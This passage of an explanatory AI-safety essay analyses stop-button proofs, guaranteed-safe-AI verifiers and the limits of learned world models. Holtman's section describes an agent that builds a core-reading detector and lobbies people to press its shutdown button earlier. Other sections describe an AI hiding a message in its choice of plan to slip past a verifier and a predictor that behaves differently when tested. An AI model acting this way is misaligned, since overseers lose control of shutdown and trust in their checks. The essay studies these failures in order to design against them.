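| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused much larger detours. To change the required distance, the researchers only had to change a number in the decision module, whereas the networks alone would have needed retraining.

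The aircraft were simulated, so the decision module had a perfect simulator: it could predict them with the same flight model that moved them. Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model, but they don't consider this overly burdensome because conventional control theory needs one too. Speed is another obstacle. Their simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a single processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could look about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real flight would probably need faster code or many processors.

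In a second experiment, robots had to cross a circle without colliding. In 20 runs with 12 robots, only 8% of the robots reached their targets. Whenever the decision module rejected a plan, every robot switched to the backup, which sent it out of the circle, and this could happen repeatedly. The researchers then let the decision module switch only some of the robots to the backup and keep the rest on course. The success rate rose to 99% with 12 robots and from 0% to 59% with 16. The safety theorem covers both versions, so a designer couldn't have used it to determine which one was useful.

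### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar division of labour for very capable AI systems. They argue that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out, and that developers of such systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee. Their proposal has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
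- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Verification uses a world model because people mostly care about outcomes. Without one, a verifier could prove that an AI system never outputs a particular DNA sequence, but not that its outputs never make anybody ill. The AI system can remain a black box. If the verifier approves its output, it doesn't matter how developers trained the system, and they can use the same world model and specification for the next one.

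Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, it comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Holtman's perfect simulator would give the right answers at any of these levels, but people deciding whether to trust a simulator can't compare its answers with the truth for every hypothetical input, so it helps if they can read the model.

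People are particularly hard to model, so the proposal is for the model to include a set of possible behaviours for each person and for the verifier to check all of them. This is the same approach as letting the one-bit counter switch at any time, and it has the same drawback. If the set is large enough to be safe, the verifier may reject harmless plans.

Refinement does not guarantee secrecy here either. If 1,024 plans would all pass the verifier, an AI system can hide a 10-bit message in its choice of plan, even though each plan is acceptable by itself. Nora Ammann, another co-author, discusses this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then only give the one correct answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter points out that the time or energy the system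 takes to answer could convey more, as in the earlier example of the factory controller with a clock.

### Does the difficulty move into the world model?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the lander would land. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80%.

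He thinks the threats that worry people most are much harder to model than a landing. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single cell, which was simpler than a human one. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

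Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model but replies that the model can be inexact as long as it allows everything that can really happen. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and see whether any pair would let it in. This would need far less computation than simulating a body, and it would err on the side of caution, blocking some useful gene therapies too.

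The reply answers the objection about exact prediction, but the example covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a human cell. The protein check would miss this, so it is a cautious model of infection but not of harm in general. Another co-author suggests in the comments that DNA synthesisers should make only sequences from an approved list. The synthesiser would then need almost no built-in biology, but a safety board would have to judge every sequence, so the proof obligation again passes to someone else.

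Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably, and that if this is possible, so are accurate world models. This second argument seems weak, because a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it might approve, while a dangerous system only needs to be right about the plan it carries out. A good model inside an AI system also doesn't help the verifier if nobody can read it. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that one can't infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the way the agent acts on its predictions.

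Their remaining reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage where experts can judge the assumptions. Ammann doesn't claim that they always can, and considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates.

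One critic in the comments calls the approach "vaporware". A defender points out that the paper was less than a year old at the time and that several funded projects were under way. The critic also argues that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This overlooks that the guarantee, like any contract, depends on an assumption about the world, and a monitor can detect when that assumption stops being true, although perhaps too late. But the critic is right that few people would expect a "guaranteed safe" system to need a backup.

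### From gatekeepers to verified software

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple originally led at the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first plan, from 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful systems should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". Part of the programme's funding was for training specialised AI systems to write the models and proofs.

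In November 2025 the agency cancelled that part. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

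*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a research agenda in which an agent learns and verifies a simplified world model at the same time, and keeps measuring how reliable that model is. The paper presents this as a vision, though some of the parts have been demonstrated separately.

Cybersecurity is an easier place to start, because a program is already a system of symbols and a model can match it very closely. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American programme in which testers mounted sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Verified components, such as the core of the seL4 operating system, withstood the attacks. Verifying such components used to take an enormous amount of human work, which AI systems may now be able to do. These AI systems don't need to be trusted, because a small, separate program can check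 their proofs.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for AI safety work. This leaves less disagreement about software than in 2024, but the dispute over models of biology and human behaviour has not changed.

Proof obligations remain even for software. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to inspect carefully. Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems. A proof about its code would still assume that the chip executes instructions as documented. The revised plan's possible applications include processors, as well as firmware checked against models of the hardware.

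## When the world can inspect the component

In the stop-button proof, constraint C3 requires the world to respond the same way whichever of three reward functions is in the agent's core. Holtman couldn't complete the proof without a condition like this, so he asked what an agent might do in a world that lacked it. He found that the agent could break the condition by building a machine that reads the core and reacts to its contents, and that the agent's own rewards would give it a reason to do so. He calls this problem *virtual self-sabotage*.

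### A detector that never fires

After the button press, the agent with the combined function $R$ builds electric cars, and an agent with $R_S$ would do the same. Somebody watching the factory could not tell which agent was running it, but a detector that read the stored function could distinguish them. In Holtman's example, the agent connects such a detector to a mechanism that slows or stops electric-car production if the core holds $R_S$.

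The core actually holds $R$, so the detector never fires and the factory never loses a car to it. The agent gains from the detector only through the balancing term. At the moment of the press, its expected total is

$$V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, Rx) + V(R'_N, R'_N x) - V(R_S, R_S x)$$

The first term is what the agent will really earn under the post-press rewards, with $R$ in its core. The other two make up the balancing term, and each describes an imagined future with a different function in the core. If C3 holds, $V(R_S, Rx)$ and $V(R_S, R_S x)$ are equal and cancel. The detector makes them differ, because the sabotage happens only in the imagined future where the core holds $R_S$. That lowers the term the agent subtracts and raises its total.

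Suppose the mechanism halves electric-car production, and people press the button after step 6. The values at the press are then approximately:

| | No detector | Detector in place |
|---|---|---|
| Real electric cars, $V(R_S, Rx)$ | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Imagined petrol cars, $V(R'_N, R'_N x)$ | 173.0 | 173.0 |
| Imagined electric cars, $V(R_S, R_S x)$, subtracted | 86.5 | 43.2 |
| Total | 173.0 | 216.2 |

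In Holtman's simulation, the agent can build the mechanism at step 3, but it loses 20 by interrupting production to do so. The bonus of 43.2 is worth about 28.4 when discounted to that step, so the agent builds the mechanism.

The agent can cut production by about half at most without triggering the penalty $g_c$, which applies whenever an agent with $R_S$ could expect less than 5 in total. With production halved, such an agent can still expect 5 from the last step alone, so the penalty never applies. A mechanism that stopped production altogether would trigger it.

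The mechanism could still do damage later. Suppose an engineer simplifies the agent's code a few steps after the press. By then the balancing term no longer affects the rewards, so $R$ and $R_S$ are input-output equivalent for the rest of the factory's life, and the engineer replaces $R$ with the simpler $R_S$. The replacement triggers the detector, and production falls by half.

### Why the agent wants an earlier press

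The bonus covers half the electric-car production from the press to the end of the factory's life, so each step earlier that the press comes adds 5, while a lobbying action gives up only 2. Holtman's traces show the result, with `S` for building the mechanism and `<` for lobbying to move the press earlier than its usual time after step 6.

| Lobbying power | Actions up to the press | Press |
|---|---|---|
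| 0.6 | `ppS<<#` | after step 5 |
| 0.7 | `<<S<#` | after step 4 |
| 0.8 | `<<S<#` | after step 4 |
| 1.0 | `p<S<#` | after step 4 |
| 1.5 | `<<S#` | after step 3 |

At a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent needs two lobbying actions to bring the press forward by one step. Valued from the start, its loss from lobbying is 2.77 and its gain is 2.95, so lobbying is barely worthwhile. At a power of 1.5, two actions bring the press forward by three steps, for a loss of 3.80 and a gain of 9.88. An even earlier press would not help the agent, because the mechanism would not exist yet. A hand calculation for a mechanism that halves production gives the same best plan as the simulation at all five lobbying powers.

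This agent never lobbied in the earlier simulations, but it now has an incentive to cause a button press, which Soares and colleagues' third requirement forbids. It also no longer acts like an agent with $R'_N$ before the press, since that agent would gain nothing from the detector. The proof fails at the step that replaces $p(Rx, a, Ry)$ with $p(R_S x, a, R_S y)$, because these probabilities are no longer equal.

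A machine that responds only to the agent's actions doesn't break the proof, although it can create a similar incentive. Holtman points out that a mechanism could easily recognise an agent with $R'_N$ after the press, because that agent would still be making petrol cars. Sabotaging it would only lower a term that the agent adds, so the agent has no reason to try. But if the agent could build a machine that doubles petrol-car production whenever such production continues after the press, it would have an incentive to build the machine and to bring about an early press, so that the imagined doubling started sooner. An agent with $R'_N$ would have the same incentives, so the theorem still holds. The problem comes from the ordinary rewards, so keeping the core secret would not fix it.

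### Shielding the core

One remedy is to make the detector impossible to build. Holtman proposes putting shielding around the agent's core, and generators of electromagnetic, acoustic and even gravitational noise outside the shielding. He would extend the safety zone and its penalty to this equipment. He argues that, unless somebody discovers new physics, no detector outside the zone could tell $R$ from $R_S$ with any reasonable certainty.

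The shielding doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the detector takes one reading at the press and fires with probability $q_S$ if the core holds $R_S$ and $q_R$ if it holds $R$. False alarms now reduce real production, so the agent's expected bonus is

$$(q_S - q_R) \times 43.2$$

If noise completely hides the signal, the two probabilities are equal and the bonus is zero. If building a detector loses the agent 20 at step 3, the difference between the probabilities must be above about 0.70 for the detector to be worth building, ignoring lobbying. If it lost the agent only 0.2, a tenth of a petrol car, a difference of 0.007 would be enough. The designers therefore have to judge their shielding against the detector the agent could build with the smallest loss.

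The analysis also has to cover detectors that don't work, which an agent with a flawed model of physics might build. The agent calculates $V(R_S, R_S x)$ with its own predictor, so it subtracts the lower value and gets the full bonus, just as if the device worked. Holtman counts this as successful self-sabotage.

Experience is unlikely to correct the mistake. The agent predicts that the device will stay silent while the core holds $R$, and a device that can't detect anything would also stay silent. Their behavior would differ only if the core held $R_S$, which the agent only imagines. The agent might discover the mistake by testing the device on another computer that holds $R_S$, but its rewards give it no reason to do so.

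### Leaving the same function in the core

Holtman doesn't find shielding very satisfying. The sabotage takes place in an imagined future, so he changes how the agent imagines that future. He defines two transformations of a reward function:

$$TN(r) = \begin{cases} R'_N & \text{if } r = R \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad TS(r) = \begin{cases} R_S & \text{if } r = R \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

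A transformed agent reads the function in its core, applies the transformation and maximises the result. An agent with $TS$ can therefore have $R$ in its core and still pursue $R_S$. Write $V^{TN}$ and $V^{TS}$ for values calculated from the actions of these agents. The new balancing term is

$$f_{cT}(rx) = V^{TN}(R'_N, rx) - V^{TS}(R_S, rx)$$

Both imagined futures now start with the agent's actual core. If the core holds $R$, the detector reads $R$ in reality and in both imagined futures, and never fires. The total at the press is 173.0 with or without the detector, so the agent would lose 20 by building it and gain nothing.

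The proof also becomes simpler. After the press, for any action $a$ that leaves the core's function unchanged,

$$\begin{aligned} &\sum_y p(Rx, a, Ry)\,\bigl(R(Rx, Ry) + \gamma V(R, Ry)\bigr) \\ &= \sum_y p(Rx, a, Ry)\,\bigl(R_S(Rx, Ry) + \gamma V^{TS}(R_S, Ry)\bigr) \end{aligned}$$

The function $p$ has the same arguments on both lines, so the proof doesn't need C3. The two reward functions also have the same arguments, so the proof doesn't need C2 either. The only constraint Holtman needs, CC1, requires that when the core holds $R$, the agent and both transformed agents always choose actions that leave $R$ there. The Unstoppable Weasel would still break this constraint.

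In return, the theorem's comparison is less intuitive. Suppose an inspector reads the core and pays a subsidy to any factory whose core holds $R_S$. The first design compares the agent with one that gets the subsidy, and the second with one that doesn't, because the inspector would find $R$ in its core. The second comparison is probably fairer, since the real agent wouldn't get the subsidy either. But it no longer shows that the agent acts like one built with $R_S$ from the start. Holtman accepts that the new equations are harder to interpret.

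Holtman's 2020 paper about the input terminal contains a third remedy. He assumes that the digital copy of the uploaded function in the core affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. A sensor inside the terminal would be harmless, because the terminal is part of the rest of the world, but a sensor that read the copy in the core would violate the assumption. He then designs a learning agent that predicts the rest of the world using only an estimate of the world's present state and the agent's action, so its predictor never receives the copy as an input. Changing the uploaded function in an imagined future therefore can't change these predictions, even if a working detector exists. From the moment it is switched on, the agent is indifferent to who controls future uploads. But if the world does respond to the copy in the core, the predictor can't take this into account,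 and Holtman suspects that some learning systems would then make more mistakes.

All three remedies concern the stored reward function, not the predictor, which remains outside the world. Holtman mentions that one could move more of the agent's machinery into the world and use the same kind of design and proof. A proof that replaced one predictor with another would then need its own version of C3, under which nothing in the world responds to which predictor the agent has.

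### Programs that read each other

Game theory has a simpler example, with no stop button or balancing term. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

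Now let each player submit a program that receives the other program's text before choosing. Program $A$ cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit $A$, both get 3. A player who switches to any other text faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

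Let $A'$ be the same program with one extra blank space in its code. It still compares the other program with the text of $A$, so $A$ and $A'$ give the same answer to every possible opponent and are input-output equivalent. They do not earn the same, however:

| Programs | Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ against $A$ | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 |
| $A'$ against $A$ | $A'$ cooperates, $A$ defects | 0 and 5 |
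| $A'$ against $A'$ | Both defect | 1 and 1 |

Replacing $A$ with $A'$ against an opponent that runs $A$ reduces a player's payoff from 3 to 0. Russell and Subramanian's definition of an environment rules out this effect, but here the environment contains another program that reads the player's code.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) found a way for programs with different texts to cooperate. They use provability logic, which deals with what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. One such program cooperates if it can prove from the opponent's code that the opponent will cooperate with it, so an extra blank space in that code makes no difference.

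But even this program responds to more than its opponent's behaviour. If arithmetic is consistent, an opponent that cooperates unless arithmetic contains a contradiction will always cooperate. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic cannot then prove its own consistency, so a program that relies on proofs in arithmetic cannot prove that this opponent will cooperate, and defects. The same program cooperates with a one-line program that always cooperates.

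### Agents without a fixed interface

Holtman's detector and the programs in the prisoner's dilemma can be described as breaching an interface that somebody has defined, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that a real agent has no well-defined interface. Their imaginary example of a "dualistic" agent is Alexei, who plays a video game that he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy, their "embedded" agent, lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as everything else in it. AIXI is dualistic, and Holtman's full agent is partly embedded, since only its reward function is in the world.

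One difficulty is that a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, they will do the same thing. Whether the second robot's action counts as an output of the first depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent.

The world may also contain somebody who can predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The agent sometimes acts at random to learn what its options lead to. If it steals during one of these random actions, the interviewer may not have been able to foresee the theft, or may excuse it as a one-off, so the agent learns that stealing is worthwhile. If it then made stealing its normal policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it. The consequences of the same theft therefore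 depend on the agent's program.

The agent can also do the inspecting. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants money chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own code and its world's code. It looks for proofs of what it would get from each choice, starting with the shortest, and acts on the first one it finds. In a world with simple code, the shortest proof is the obvious one, and the agent takes the ten dollars.

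Demski and Garrabrant then replace this world with one that provably pays the same for each choice but has more complicated code. The obvious proof is now long, and a misleading proof may be shorter. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent found a proof of $P$, it would take the five. Both halves of $P$ would then be true, the second because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So the agent proves $P$ and takes the five dollars.

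The two worlds are input-output equivalent, but the agent earns 10 in one and 5 in the other. The agent's choice depends on the length of a proof about the world's code, and the induction behind the substitution principle has no step that covers proof length or running time.

An embedded agent may be unable to have a perfect simulator. A complete model of the world would have to fit inside the agent, yet it would also have to include the agent and therefore the model itself. Predictions can also affect what they predict. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who wants to show the final route of an unfinished road, while the construction crew reads the map and builds the road somewhere else. If the crew turns left whenever the map gives left a probability below one half, and turns right otherwise, any probability the mapmaker gives will be wrong. Holtman avoids this problem because nobody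 in his model can read the predictions.

### What remains of the substitution argument

The substitution principle is a theorem about expressions, and none of these examples refutes it. A designer can count stored code as another output, like the electricity meter's reading, but each added output makes fewer components equivalent. If the world can read a component's entire code and respond to any difference, as program $A$ does, only an exact copy is a safe replacement.

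Copies of the agent do not by themselves make substitution unsafe. If two robots affect the world only through their actions, an engineer can replace the program in one or both with an equivalent program and nothing else will change. Copies do cast doubt on the step where the agent compares its possible actions. Holtman's equations calculate what would follow from each action while the rest of the world stays as it is. If a second robot is bound to do whatever the first one does, it is unclear whether the second robot's action counts as part of "the rest of the world".

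Demski and Garrabrant's deeper objection is that comparing how different agents would do in the same situation requires first dividing the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole in it. They say this division is "most of the work". Contextual equivalence starts from the same division, but the rules of the programming language determine what can fit into the hole and how the surrounding program can use it. The physical world has no such rules, so a proof about a physical agent has to assume them.

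Holtman acknowledges this gap in his 2020 paper. He calls the agent's computing core a "Platonic entity" and notes that a real core can lose power or be damaged. But he considers Demski and Garrabrant's research agenda highly speculative, because it requires breakthroughs on old puzzles about self-reference before it can make anything safer. He prefers established engineering. His example design puts the core in its own building and sounds an alarm if anything new comes within five metres of it.

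Shielding is a reasonable answer to the detector, since it only has to make a detector not worth building. It helps less with the interviewer, who can read a copy of the source code without going near the core.

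## When the simulator is learned and imperfect

An agent in a real factory would have to learn its predictor from experience, and the predictor would make mistakes. How much this matters depends on the kind of claim being proved. A *relative claim* is about two agents that use the same world model, for example that both take the same action. It can be true even if the model is badly wrong. An *absolute claim* is about what will happen in the world, for example that the factory will stop making petrol cars after a button press. It depends on the model being accurate about those events.

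Suppose the car factory's predictor has the two production lines mixed up. Before the button press, the agent is rewarded for making petrol cars, so it runs the electric line and gets a reward of 10 per step instead of 20. After the press, it is rewarded for making electric cars, so it runs the petrol line and gets −20 per step. An agent with only the post-press rewards $R_S$ and the same predictor would run the petrol line too. Holtman's theorem that the two agents act alike therefore holds at every step, even though the factory does the opposite of what people wanted.

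One step of experience would correct that mistake, but others can last longer. If running the paint shop at full power blows a fuse in the button's receiver, and the predictor has no data on this, the agent may disable its own button even though it has no incentive to. An agent that never had a button would have run the paint shop the same way, so the relative claim still holds.

### What the learned estimator has to satisfy

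Holtman models a learning agent by replacing the true probabilities $p(rx, a, sy)$ with an estimate $p_L(rx, a, sy)$, which improves as the agent gains experience. He says his proofs remain valid if the $p_L$ in use at each time is consistent enough to satisfy constraint C2.

This is probably a slip. C2 is about reward functions and doesn't mention probabilities, so no predictor can satisfy or violate it. C3 is the constraint on probabilities, and for a learned predictor it becomes

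$$p_L(Rx, a, Ry) = p_L(R'_N x, a, R'_N y) = p_L(R_S x, a, R_S y)$$

for all $x$, $y$ and $a$. One of Holtman's passages on virtual self-sabotage also names C2 where the argument is about C3.

With this correction, his statement is right about the algebra, which holds even if the probabilities are wrong. Both agents also learn from the same data, because their experience is recorded in $x$, the part of the state they share.

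The corrected condition applies to the predictor, so a predictor can violate it even in a world that satisfies C3. Suppose the training data come from several factories, and those with $R_S$ in the core happened to be older and built 10% fewer electric cars. The predictor might learn to associate $R_S$ with low output. The balancing term then subtracts about 77.8 instead of 86.5, and the agent expects 181.6 at the press instead of 173.0. At a lobbying power of 3, one lobbying action in step 3 would bring the press forward by three steps. Valued from the start, this action loses the agent 1.62 and gains it 1.98, so the agent lobbies. The false correlation has the same effect as a detector, so the agent doesn't need to build one.

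The proof requires two more things of $p_L$. Its estimates must add up to 1 for every action. If they add up to 0.99 for one action and 1.01 for another, a balancing term of 86.5 gives the second action an unearned advantage of 1.7 in the step after the press. Some estimates must also be exactly zero, because C1 refers to actions that are *certain* to leave the reward function unchanged. Many neural networks produce probabilities with softmax, a function that never returns exactly zero. Under such a predictor, no action is certain to leave the reward function unchanged, so C1 fails. A designer could set the small probabilities to zero by hand, but would then be asserting that nothing can change the core.

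Holtman's improved design, which leaves $R$ in the core in both imagined futures, suits a learned predictor better. The predictor receives the same core contents in every calculation, so a mistake in what it has learned about $R_S$ does not affect the result. The design still needs its own version of C1.

### How prediction errors add up

An absolute claim requires knowing how much a small error in each prediction can affect the outcome of a long plan. A standard result called the *simulation lemma* limits this effect.

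Let $p$ be the true probabilities and $q$ the learned ones. Their *total-variation distance* for a given state and action is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, and that the reward for each step is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the current state and action. The total reward, discounted by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step, is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

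Fix a policy, and write $V_p$ and $V_q$ for its value under the two sets of probabilities. The reward for the current step is the same under both, so it cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. If the policy takes action $a$ in state $w$,

$$V_p(w) - V_q(w) = \gamma \sum_{w'} p(w,a,w')\bigl(V_p(w') - V_q(w')\bigr) + \gamma \sum_{w'} \bigl(p(w,a,w') - q(w,a,w')\bigr) V_q(w')$$

Let $D$ be the largest difference between $V_p$ and $V_q$ in any state. The first sum is an average of such differences, so it is at most $D$. The second sum is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because the worst the error can do is to move a probability of $\varepsilon$ from states worth nothing to states worth the maximum. Therefore

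$$D \le \gamma D + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the value can be wrong by up to 0.9 out of a possible 10, so a 1% error per step can lead to an error of up to 9% in the value.

A simple machine comes close to this limit. It earns 1 per step while it works, and at each step it has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently. Under a model that leaves out breakdowns, the machine's value is 10, but its true value is $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.99)$, or about 9.17.

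If an agent also uses the wrong model to choose its policy, the loss can double. The model may overrate the policy the agent chooses by 0.9 and underrate the best policy by 0.9, so the agent can lose up to 1.8 compared with the best policy. Suppose it has to choose between two machines:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step while working | 0.92 | 1 |
| Breakdown chance in the model | 0 | 1% |
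| True breakdown chance | 1% | 0 |
| Value in the model | 9.20 | 9.17 |
| True value | 8.44 | 10 |

The agent chooses machine A and loses 1.56, although the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than 0.01.

The limit rises quickly as the agent plans further ahead. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a limit of 99 out of a possible 100, which rules out almost nothing. The limit is also slightly higher in Holtman's model, where the reward depends on the next state, so the agent can mispredict the current reward too. This removes the factor $\gamma$ from the numerator, and with $\gamma$ at 0.9 a fixed policy's value can be wrong by 1.0. Rewards in the car factory range from −20 to 20, so for a factory that ran forever the limit would be 40. A lobbying action gives up only 2 units of reward. Accuracy to within 1% is therefore not enough to prove that an agent won't lobby,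 which is a good reason to prefer a relative claim where one is available.

### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

The lemma gives a worst case, but errors that average out to zero also lead to bad choices, as with the thousand untried actions in the car factory. Two options are enough to show why. Suppose the factory could switch to one of two untried processes, each really worth 10. The predictor values each at 8 or 12 with equal probability, so each estimate is right on average. The agent looks at the higher one:

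| Estimate for the first process | Estimate for the second process | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the higher estimate averages 11, although both processes are worth 10.

If the agent can also choose a familiar process that it knows is worth 10.5, it should always do so, but it chooses an untried process in three cases out of four. If it lowered every uncertain estimate by 2, as Holtman's proposal to discount uncertain predictions suggests, it would always choose the familiar one. But the agent would have to learn its estimates of uncertainty too. If it overrates a process and is wrongly confident in that estimate, the discount does not protect it, and a search through many options will tend to find such cases.

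The discount can also interfere with the stop-button proof. A running agent has $R$ in its core, so it has plenty of experience with $R$ and perhaps none with $R'_N$ or $R_S$. A sensible measure of uncertainty would therefore discount both imagined futures in the balancing term. If it takes 10% off each, the agent's expected total at the press is $86.5 + 155.7 - 77.8$, or about 164.3 (the terms shown are rounded), compared with 173.0 without a press. At a lobbying power of 3, delaying the press by three steps gains 1.44 and loses 1.18, so the agent lobbies for a later press. The improved design also avoids this problem, provided that the measure of uncertainty depends on what is in the core and not on which rewards the agent imagines pursuing.

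### What testing supports

The simulation lemma requires a bound on the error for every state and action, and tests can't provide one. Estimating a single probability near one half to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 trials of the same action in the same state. But in Holtman's model each state contains a complete record of the past, so no state occurs twice. Any estimate therefore has to treat different states as similar, and its accuracy depends on that assumption.

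Tests can put an upper bound on how often a predictor fails on inputs of a particular kind. Suppose engineers draw 10,000 inputs independently from some distribution, and the predictor passes on all of them. If its true failure rate were $f$, it would pass every test with probability $(1-f)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an $f$ of about 0.0003, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%.

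The limit applies only to the distribution used in the tests. Tests run only in summer, for example, provide no evidence about the predictor's accuracy in winter. If the predictor contains an agent that can recognise a test, the results may provide little evidence about how it behaves when it is not being tested.

A failure rate that would be harmless in a predictor used for a few ordinary questions can be dangerous when a planner uses the predictor to compare many plans, even if the planner never leaves the tested distribution. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.03%, and the planner compares 10,000 fresh plans drawn from that distribution. It has a 95% chance of encountering at least one failure. If that failure makes a bad plan look excellent, the planner will choose it.

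Nayebi proposes that a verifier test a whole agent by running it in a simulator many times, each for a fixed number of steps, and estimating how often it violates corrigibility. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one whose probability of a violation is exactly zero, but the procedure declares an agent safe if its estimate is below one quarter. An agent that violates corrigibility in a tenth of its runs would probably pass. A stricter threshold and more runs would catch that agent, but no finite number of runs can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

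The balancing term is especially hard to test. At the press, it compares two futures that never happen, one in which the agent carries on under its old rewards and one in which its core holds $R_S$. Engineers can count the cars that the factory builds after the press, but they can never observe whether petrol cars would have been worth 173.0. They could compare the prediction with results from other factories where nobody pressed the button, if they assumed that those factories were similar enough.

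An error here does no harm to the relative claim if the agent calculates the balancing term with the same predictor that it uses for planning. If the agent expects 150 from carrying on, for example, the term compensates it for exactly 150. But if a separate module supplies the term, an error can give the agent a reason to lobby. If the module overestimates the output of petrol cars by 10% while the agent's own predictor is accurate, the agent would expect a bonus of 17.3 at the press. At a lobbying power of 2, it would gain 2.49 and lose 1.46 by bringing the press forward two steps, so it would lobby. An agent that learned by trial and error from the rewards it received could discover the same bonus without predicting it.

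The penalty $g_c$, which protects the electric-car line, depends on the predictor's accuracy in any case. If the predictor wrongly expects a rusting electric-car line to work, the penalty never applies and the agent doesn't repair the line. People would discover the fault only after the button press, when they needed the line.

### Fixing part of the model by hand

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) takes a different approach, in which the designers deliberately make some of the agent's predictions false. He describes an agent with two diagrams. The *learning world* is where the agent acts and collects observations. The *planning world* is a model the agent builds in its computing core to choose its next action. A learned function $L$ predicts how the environment in the planning world responds to actions, while the designers draw the rest of the planning world's diagram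 by hand.

Holtman calls a learning system "reasonable" if $L$ eventually becomes a good enough approximation of the real environment. The required accuracy depends on the application, and he suggests that the criterion could be a minimum score on a benchmark test. Such a score provides little evidence about situations that the benchmark leaves out.

In Holtman's simplest example, the planning world ends after $N$ steps, although the real agent goes on acting. The agent therefore has no reason to begin a project whose benefits come only after those steps, which makes it easier for people to oversee. The short horizon also limits how far prediction errors can add up. When the simulation lemma's argument is applied over five steps, with $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, a policy's value can be wrong by at most 0.07 out of a possible 4.1, or less than 2%, compared with 9% for an infinite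 horizon. Holtman adds that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

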